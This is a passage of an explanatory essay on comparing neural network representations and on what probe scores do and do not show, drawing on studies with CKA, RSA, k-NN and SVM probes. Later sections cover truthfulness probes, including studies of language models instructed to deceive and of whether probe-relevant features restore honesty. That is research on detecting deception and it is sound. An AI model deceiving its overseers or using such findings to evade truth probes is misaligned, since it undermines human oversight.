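(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2) ‖w‖²

The first term rewards predictions that line up with the targets, and the second penalises large weights, with b setting the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Xᵀz / (nb)

so the predictions are Xw = K_X z / (nb). The second system's predictions are K_Y z / (nb). The agreement between the two sets of predictions is their dot product, which is proportional to

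zᵀ K_X K_Y z

We now average over random tasks whose targets z_i are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of z_i z_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of K_X K_Y remain. Their sum is Σ K_X(i, j) K_Y(i, j), the numerator of CKA. Each system's average agreement with itself is proportional to ‖K_X‖² for X and ‖K_Y‖² for Y. Dividing the average agreement between the two systems by the square root of the product of these self-agreements cancels the constants and gives CKA exactly.

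The "best" probe in this result has the direction Xᵀz. For two classes of equal size, with targets of +1 and −1, this vector points from one class mean to the other, which is the direction of the difference-of-means probe. In the toy data it is (10, 1). Linear CKA is therefore closer to an average over difference-of-means probes than over SVMs.

If the penalty applies to the size of the predictions instead of the weights, the same argument leads to canonical correlation analysis, an older method whose score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either system. Harvey and colleagues also connect their framework to Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points onto another as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar average readouts, but the converse does not hold.

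An average over random tasks can be high even when a system fails completely on a task that matters. If a second system keeps only the first coordinate of each toy point, the CKA between the two systems is 0.94. In the original system, a straight line perfectly separates the points whose second coordinate is at least 2, (0, 2) and (4, 3), from the rest. In the second system, (0, 0) and (0, 2) have the same embedding, as do (4, 0) and (4, 3), so no classifier can label more than four of the six points correctly. To check a specific property, a researcher can use its labels as z and compute the agreement for that task alone.

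### The equivalent score for k-NN

The result does not cover k-NN, because the derivation depends on predictions of the form Xw. In such predictions, every input contributes through a dot product, however far away it is, whereas k-NN uses only the nearest neighbours. Harvey and colleagues also leave SVMs to future work. An SVM's weights do not change in simple proportion to the targets, since changing the labels can change which points are support vectors.

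The averaging step does work for k-NN if we replace K_X with a table of neighbours. Let S_X(i, j) be 1/k if input j is one of the k nearest neighbours of input i, and 0 otherwise. A k-NN probe that predicts numbers by averaging its neighbours' values then predicts S_X z. Averaging the agreement over the same random tasks and scaling it in the same way gives

score = average over inputs of (number of neighbours shared by both systems) / k

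The mutual-nearest-neighbour score compares two embeddings by the neighbours that k-NN relies on, much as linear CKA compares them by the linear structure that linear readouts rely on. Huh and colleagues used the score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that image and language models arrange the same content more similarly as they become more capable.

In the toy data with k = 2, stretching the second coordinate by ten preserves seven of the 12 neighbour-list entries, for a score of 0.58. Random lists would score k/(n − 1), or 0.40, on average, so the score is hard to interpret without its chance level. The score also depends on k. When k is large enough to include every other input, any two systems score 1.

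Schiekiera and colleagues found that different language models' noun neighbourhoods overlapped far more than expected by chance. Preprocessing can affect such scores as much as it affects a k-NN probe. For example, whitening greatly improved the image–caption score that Yang and colleagues tested.

### Which changes leave each result the same

| Method | Labels needed | Question it answers | Changes that leave the result the same |
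|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, Euclidean | Yes | Do nearby inputs share a label? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly scaling all the embeddings |
| Linear SVM | Yes | Can a flat boundary with a wide margin separate the classes? | Shifting, rotating or mirroring; uniform scaling if C is adjusted |
| RSA, Euclidean with ranks | No | Do two systems rank pairs of inputs by distance in the same order? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly scaling either system |
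| Linear CKA | No | Do two systems' linear readouts agree on average over random tasks? | Shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly scaling either system |

If the embeddings are multiplied by s, C must be divided by s² for the SVM to find the same boundary. A probe's labelled examples and test inputs must undergo the same transformation, but RSA and CKA allow a different transformation for each system because they never compare a point in one system with a point in the other.

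The values in the table depend on the distance measure. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of each embedding but is sensitive to shifts. Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns and is common in RSA, does not depend on a pattern's length or its mean over coordinates, so it can be zero for two patterns that are not identical.

Unequal stretching of the coordinates can alter all four results, although linearly separable classes stay separable.

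### Photographs, drawings and sketches

*From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) applied both RSA and linear SVMs to the same layers of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The 126 images showed 42 objects, each as a photograph, a line drawing and a rougher sketch. The network recognised 79 per cent of the photographs, 14 per cent of the drawings and 2 per cent of the sketches, while people recognised 97, 96 and 90 per cent.

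For RSA, the researchers made a distance table for each style at each layer, then correlated the tables. The correlation between photographs and drawings rose up to the fourth of five pooling layers, then fell sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches was close to zero by the last layer they tested.

The late layers still encoded something about the objects in drawings, even though they arranged drawings differently from photographs. SVMs trained and tested on drawings alone could distinguish natural objects from manufactured ones better than chance from the fourth pooling layer onwards, and could do the same for sketches from the second.

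The two methods also disagreed in the other direction at the fourth pooling layer. The distance tables for photographs and drawings matched best there, but an SVM trained on photographs was no better than chance on drawings. A shift in the embeddings, one of the changes in the table of invariances, could explain this. If we add 10 to the first coordinate of every toy point, the distances do not change and RSA gives a perfect score of 1. But the SVM fitted to the original points assigns all the shifted ones to class B, as does 1-NN with the original points as its bank. Singer and colleagues found that drawings and sketches increasingly formed their own cluster from the third pooling layer onwards, which is consistent with such a shift. The small number of images could also have made transfer harder to detect.

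In the same study, a copy of VGG-16 with random weights also showed rising similarity between photographs and drawings, so part of the match came from the network's design. The researchers also used RSA to compare the network with human judgement. They asked 742 people which of three objects was the odd one out and turned the answers into a table of similarities, which correlated with the network's tables for all three styles in later layers. No one could fit a k-NN or SVM probe to those answers directly, because they contain no embeddings.

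### Different features, similar distances

Two systems can have matching distance tables even though they respond to different features of their inputs. Suppose one system responds only to how shiny an object is and another only to its shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, and dogs are neither. The two systems would produce similar tables for a set of such objects.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect and produced it deliberately. They trained one VGG-16 network on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained on the copies classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed close to chance without it.

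The researchers chose the ten pixel positions in three ways. In one version, categories that were far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels that were far apart in the image. In another, the two sets of distances were unrelated, and in the third they were negatively correlated. With the pixels present, the first version's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The other two versions scored much lower. On images without the pixels, all three scores were low.

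A repeat of the experiment used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch added to each image matched the monkeys' distance table as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. A high RSA score between a network and a brain is therefore weak evidence that they use the same features. Testing on several sets of images helps, because a match that depends on a coincidence in one set should weaken in another.

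Probes face a similar problem, because they may decode a category label through the added pixel. But they at least make the property under study explicit, so a researcher can remove the suspected shortcut and see whether accuracy falls.

### Similar distances, different neurons

Bertram and colleagues studied individual neurons, the opposite end of Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's ordering. A distance table discards this level of detail, and rotating the toy data by 45 degrees shows what can be lost. Before the rotation, only the first coordinate separates the classes by itself, but afterwards either coordinate does. The rotation spreads the class information over two units instead of one, yet k-NN, the SVM, RSA and CKA all give the same results as before.

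In the main experiment, they trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and examined the layer before the output, which has 800 units. In half of the networks, an extra loss pushed units that preferred the same digit to respond alike, so that the units formed specialised groups. They compared both kinds of network with ordinary ones, using 20 random starts:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with grouped units |
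|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The third measure treats each unit as a point positioned by its responses to the inputs, and scores how well the distances between units in one network can be matched to those in another. This score fell by almost half, while RSA and CKA did not change significantly and accuracy on normal digits stayed at about 98 per cent. A stronger version of the extra loss lowered RSA to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, so both are somewhat sensitive to the change. The extra loss also made individual units more selective, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of grouping.

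In a separate test on mouse recordings and several artificial networks, Bertram and colleagues compared subsets of about 100 neurons with the full population. The neurons in each subset were either spread widely over the response types or concentrated in ten tight groups. In recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice watching moving gratings, RSA was 0.88 for both kinds of subset, and CKA was 0.92 and 0.93. k-NN accuracy (k = 5) was 0.80 for the widely spread neurons but only 0.20 for the grouped ones.

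That drop is uncertain because it may come from only three runs. Both averages are based on five runs and have a standard deviation of 0.40, which is what runs scoring only 0 or 1 would produce. In eight of the 12 data sets where the researchers measured k-NN accuracy, grouping the neurons did not lower it.

k-NN results could plausibly still change when RSA results do not. The recordings covered 40 combinations of speed and direction, which make 780 pairs. RSA uses the distances between all of these pairs, so a few small distances can change order with little effect on the RSA score, but a k-NN probe depends on those small distances.

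How much networks with similar geometry can differ in their units may depend on how hard their task is. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that for minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, a match between layers implies a match between individual units. They consider two networks whose embeddings are related by a linear map plus a shift at two adjacent layers. A rectifier's output bends where the unit's input crosses zero. For the correspondence to hold both before and after the rectifiers, the map must send each bend in one network to a bend in the other, which pairs up the units.

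The theorem covers only units whose bends affect the next layer on the task's inputs. If the task requires at least m such units and the layer has d units in total, the share of matching units is at least m/d. Suppose handwritten digits required only 40 of the 800 units in Bertram and colleagues' network. The theorem would then guarantee a match for only 5 per cent of the units, even if the linear correspondence were exact. The two results are therefore compatible. An easy task in a wide layer leaves plenty of room to reorganise the units without changing the distances much, far more than a hard task in a narrow layer does.

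## What a high probe score does not show

Suppose a probe predicts from layer 20 of a language model whether a statement is true. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents truth at layer 20 and uses it. That conclusion needs three premises besides the score:

1. The score reflects how the embeddings are arranged, not what the probe learned by itself.
2. The labels stand for the named property, not for something that happens to accompany it in the data.
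3. The network's later layers use the information that the probe finds.

Any of these can be false while the score stays high.

### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes do on labels that have no linguistic meaning. They used ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

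selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, wide hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, narrow hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The wide neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, although the linear probe also memorised a great deal.

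Untrained networks give another baseline, which shows how much of a score comes from training. A linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on a version whose context-reading layers had random weights, so training barely changed the score. It changed control accuracy more, from 75.7 per cent on the untrained layer to 65.2 per cent on the trained one. Word identities were harder to recover from the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on other properties there.

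*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. The task assigns each word a random tag, and the embedding encodes the word. The paper's method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5 per cent on a control task. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control accuracy therefore reflects both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can identify words from the embedding.

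A control task is therefore most useful when it copies a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between labels and position but removed any other link between labels and states. The real probes' AUROC was higher than that of probes trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their success.

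### Whether k-NN is a simple probe

A k-NN probe fits no weights, but with k = 1 it reproduces the labels of its own bank perfectly, even if those labels are random.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a method with no learned parameters can solve Hewitt and Liang's control task. It looks up each word's tag in the training data and gives new words the most common tag. Its accuracy is

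1 − (share of new words) × (error rate of always guessing the most common tag)

Suppose a lookup table correctly tags every word seen in training and gives every new word the most common tag. If 4 per cent of test words are new and the most common tag is correct for 15 per cent of them, the table's accuracy is 96.6 per cent. A 1-NN probe, which has no fitted parameters, behaves much like this table if the nearest neighbour of each word's embedding is usually another occurrence of the same word. The number of fitted parameters is therefore a poor measure of a probe's simplicity.

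k-NN is inflexible in another way, since it cannot learn which coordinates to ignore. If an embedding's neighbours share a grammatical role instead of a word, 1-NN will fail the control task despite its unlimited memory. A linear probe might still pass by finding directions that identify words. Whether k-NN counts as simple thus depends on the embedding, and a control score is more informative than a label such as "non-parametric".

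A researcher can limit memorisation by using a large k. With k = 20, a word that occurs three times in the bank can supply at most three of the 20 votes. Putting all occurrences of a word on the same side of the split works better. No probe can then do better than guessing on the control task, because the tag of a new word is random.

SVMs need the same checks, since a Gaussian SVM with a large γ and a linear SVM on a very wide embedding can both memorise random labels.

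### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and an embedding R, which is the amount of uncertainty about T that R removes:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the embedding, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average log loss on new data estimates H(T | R) and, apart from sampling error, is never below it. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and an embedding that encodes it.

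The same reasoning is an objection to all probing. If different sentences always have different embeddings, each embedding determines its sentence and contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT meets this condition, and the injectivity proof by Nikolaou and colleagues supports it for standard decoder-only models. The amount of information is then a property of the language that no experiment on the network can change.

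The main reply is that probes measure how easily a classifier can extract information. Alain and Bengio's lion example illustrated the difference between containing information and making it easy to extract. Later layers of the network are also limited in how they can extract information, so its form affects what the network can use. Pimentel and colleagues accepted in 2020 that measuring this was a reasonable goal, but said that "ease of extraction" still lacked a rigorous definition.

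One study compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a vector that does not depend on the sentence. In English, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, but in Turkish it was 0.36 with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory, BERT's embeddings contain at least as much information as the identity of the word, so the Turkish result must come from the difficulty of fitting a probe to limited data.

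*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues, from theory and experiments, that randomising the labels and randomising the embeddings are equivalent controls.

The objection succeeds against the bare claim that a layer contains information about a property, but not against the claim that a linear SVM fitted to 5,000 examples decodes the property with 95 per cent accuracy. The best probe depends on the purpose. A restricted probe is better for learning what the next layer can readily use, while the strongest available probe is better for checking whether published embeddings reveal patients' diagnoses.

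### When the labels stand for something else

A property may be predictable from superficial features of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that such features achieve the floor and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes of language models. Some of them predicted users' age, gender, education and socio-economic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier that saw only short sequences of text from the conversations reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the results do not show whether the model represents its users.

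Other findings partly held up. For places around the world, the letters in the place names alone predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.61, but the probes explained well over half of the remaining variance. For places within New York City, the letters gave an R² of 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 for a small model and 0.36 for a large one. These probe scores are therefore not evidence that either model represents a map of the city.

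Benchmarks for detecting hallucinations have a similar problem. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that four of six test collections put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, where Aiersilan's probes were nearly perfect, a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own probe scored 0.96, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

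Two kinds of supervised probe did, however, reach 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B on HaluBench, another collection of freely written answers. The same probes scored close to chance on RAGTruth, where human experts had checked answers based on supplied documents. Hidden states therefore carry a usable signal about some errors, but that signal does not work across all of these collections.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the signal probes detect is knowledge recall. A model that has learned little about an obscure person may guess their birthplace. Asked for Barack Obama's birthplace, it may wrongly answer "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. The Chicago error, like a correct answer, involves recalling something real about Obama.

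To separate these cases, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers:

| Predictor | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated errors | LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors |
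|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Monthly Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views perform nearly as well as the probe on unassociated errors, even though they contain no information about what the model is computing. The probe does retain some signal on associated errors, so recall doesn't fully explain its performance. Only 16 per cent of LLaMA's errors were associated (about 29 per cent among the most popular subjects), so an overall score would mostly reflect the easy cases. The study covers only short factual completions.

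### Truthfulness probes on unfamiliar inputs

Testing a probe on new kinds of input helps identify what it has learned. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

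A probe with an AUROC of 0 uses as much information about the labels as one with an AUROC of 1, but it ranks the classes in reverse order. One explanation for such a score on negated statements is that the layers where it occurs encode whether the words belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well to negated statements.

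In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. Each probe was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on, so a badly placed decision boundary could not explain a drop in a probe's score.

For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on a collection of simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model. This happened with both linear and nonlinear probes, even on questions that the model normally answered correctly. Translation into French or Spanish also lowered the scores, although it did not make the text less predictable. Negation did not lower the scores of the nonlinear probes, which fits the finding in *Testing the Limits* that truth can remain decodable after negation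 even when the old direction no longer separates true statements from false ones.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to its training data. Their result could also arise because a typo in a name can remove information needed to judge the statement. Garg shows how to separate these explanations when the highest achievable R² is known. In a small transformer trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a change in the data lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered 78 per cent of the available gap before the change and 82 per cent after. The probe's score fell because the new data contained less information, rather than because the representation was worse.

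A probe also cannot learn to tell the true answer from the answer the model is supposed to give if every training example comes from a model told to answer honestly, because the two are then always the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends including examples in which the model has been told to deceive. It also recommends reporting results for one frozen probe across all conditions, alongside results for probes refitted to each condition. If the frozen probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the information is still there in a different form.

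The best evidence for a more general truth signal also comes from transfer. Garg's text-only classifier scored 97 to 99 per cent on statements comparing the sizes of numbers, so a probe's success within those data sets is weak evidence of a truth signal. But a text-only classifier trained on the number statements scored 49 per cent on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97 per cent, so wording cannot explain the probes' success there. This is evidence of a signal shared by two quite different kinds of statement, though not necessarily one that covers every kind of falsehood.

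### When the network does not use the information

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2019) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the idea that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. A classifier is external to the brain and is trained on labels that the brain may not have. It can use any pattern that correlates with those labels, but a pattern represents something for the brain only if the brain uses it.

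Ritchie and colleagues argue that the biological plausibility of linear classifiers shows only that another neuron could read the information, not that one does. They are replying to a common defence of these classifiers, that a neuron can also compute a weighted sum. They suggest looking for a link with behaviour, for instance by checking whether people categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary. Such a link is stronger evidence than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation.

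The argument applies to artificial networks too. If the next layer multiplies the second coordinate of an embedding by zero, a probe can perfectly decode a property stored only in that coordinate, even though the property has no effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore reserves the word "encoded" for information that the model uses. Other researchers use it for anything a probe can decode, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

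Artificial networks have one great advantage over brains, which is that researchers can change any activation and run the rest of the network. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from BERT's embeddings and observed the effect on its word predictions. The removal method fits a linear classifier with weights w and deletes that direction from every embedding:

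h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The method then fits a new classifier to what remains, and repeats these steps until linear classifiers can no longer predict the property. Elazar and colleagues found that a high probe score did not imply that BERT used the property for its predictions.

Information can also be decodable at many more layers than those where it strongly influences the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a direction separating visual from language embeddings in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Probes along this direction were informative throughout layers 0 to 15, but changing the embeddings along it had the largest effect at layer 5.

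Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a truth probe mattered to Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features drawn from a dictionary of 16,384. They then deleted small sets of features while the model answered true-or-false questions under instructions to deceive:

| 16 features deleted | Answers that changed |
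|---|---|
| Important to both the probe and the output | 13% |
| Important to the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Features that mattered only to the probe had some effect, but less than half that of the shared features. Part of this difference arises because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their estimated influence on the output. On separate test data, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2 and 8.5 per cent. Deleting the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False" and did not make the answers more accurate, so the experiment gave some control over the answer but did not restore honesty.

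### How interventions mislead

An intervention can fail because it uses the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's embeddings. They then replaced the component of one person's embedding along the probe's direction with another person's. If the model used that direction, the decade of birth it predicted for the first person should have moved towards the second person's.

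| How the direction was chosen | Error in decoding birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit, no penalty on large weights | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Fit with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the effects of swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The direction that decoded best had no effect, since 13.7 is also the error without any swap. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along a principal direction of the embeddings, the weight is

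w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. Take one direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.1, they are 0.45 and 0.01.

A researcher who tested only the unpenalised probe might wrongly conclude that the model did not use any linear representation of birth year. The decoding error in the first row is also misleadingly low, because the researchers measured it on the examples used for fitting. A linear SVM with a very large C carries a similar risk. k-NN on raw embeddings largely ignores directions with little variance, but it provides no single direction to change.

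Removal can also be incomplete, since deleting every direction that a linear classifier can use may leave curved patterns intact, such as the exclusive-or arrangement. Removal can delete too much as well. In BlueDot's puzzle network, "food" and "country" shared one direction, so deleting "food" would have deleted "country" too. In the toy data, the SVM's direction is the first coordinate. Once that is deleted, no classifier can label more than four of the six points correctly, but a second round of deletion would leave nothing.

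Large changes to embeddings may push them into regions that the network never normally reaches, so a change in behaviour could reflect general damage. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered only "True" or "False". *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an experiment on a model's written reasoning, with quality checks set in advance. The first intervention failed these checks, so the paper describes the result as uninterpretable.

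A second, exploratory intervention in that paper strongly affected which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without it. A null result like this does not prove that the model does not use a property, because the probe may have missed part of the relevant information, or the information may have been spread out in a form that the swap could not alter.

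### What a low score means

Low scores are ambiguous for similar reasons. One of the clearest examples is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs. Garg compared probes for the state of each square with a baseline that knew who had placed each disc but ignored flips:

| Labels for each square | Baseline | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
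| Black, white or empty | 80% | 74% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 99% |

The network tracks flips in a linear form relative to the player whose turn it is, although it seems not to from the first row alone. Players alternate, so "black" means "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, and a single flat boundary cannot separate black from white on both. A nonlinear probe did better than the baseline even with the black-and-white labels.

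Before concluding that a property is absent, a researcher should try other labels, layers, tokens and types of probe, rescale the coordinates, and check whether the score is still rising with more examples. The researcher can also add a known signal of realistic size to the embeddings and confirm that the probe detects it. If the property still doesn't show up, the researcher can conclude only that these probes did not find it with this much data.

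### A study design

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) combines many of these safeguards. It tests whether irrelevant details in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory, change a model's confidence in the correct answer. Each problem had four versions that differed only in the detail, and all four stayed on the same side of the split. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B predicted which problems were sensitive to these details with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier using only the words in the prompt scored 0.651, and one using the model's output uncertainty scored 0.727.

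The last comparison matters most for practical use, because the probe was not clearly better than a signal available without hidden states. Switching off four attention heads in one layer removed the sensitivity on 20 strongly affected problems, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This shows that the heads contribute to the sensitivity, but not that the probe's direction does.

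The same approach could test whether an image classifier represents the time of day. Suppose a researcher has day and night photographs from 300 fixed cameras:

1. Put all the photographs from a camera on the same side of the split. This also keeps near-duplicates together.
2. Record three baselines: the most common label, a classifier that sees only brightness and colour, and the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.
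3. Fit k-NN, a linear SVM and a Gaussian SVM, choosing k, C and γ without the test cameras. Repeat with one random label per camera. These scores should be at chance, and a higher score would point to leakage.
4. Freeze the probes and test them on bright long-exposure photographs taken at night and dark ones taken during daytime storms, where brightness suggests the wrong answer.
5. Choose in advance the object classes whose scores differ most between day and night. For pairs of photographs from one camera, swap the embeddings' components along the linear SVM's direction and measure those scores. Compare the result with swaps along random directions that change the embedding by the same amount, and check that accuracy on unrelated classes holds up.

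| Outcome | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The probes do no better than brightness and colour | The scores are no evidence of anything beyond those features |
| They beat brightness and colour, but the untrained network does equally well | The network's design makes time of day decodable, with no visible contribution from training |
| They beat all the baselines but fail on the unusual photographs | The probes rely on something that usually accompanies time of day |
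| The linear SVM succeeds and k-NN fails | A direction carries the property but has little influence on distances |
| k-NN or the Gaussian SVM succeeds and the linear SVM fails | The property is decodable, but not with a flat boundary |
| The linear SVM also succeeds on the unusual photographs, but the swap has no effect | Time of day is decodable in varied conditions, and whether the network uses it remains open |
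| The swap moves the chosen scores as predicted and the random swaps do not | The network uses information along this direction for those classes |
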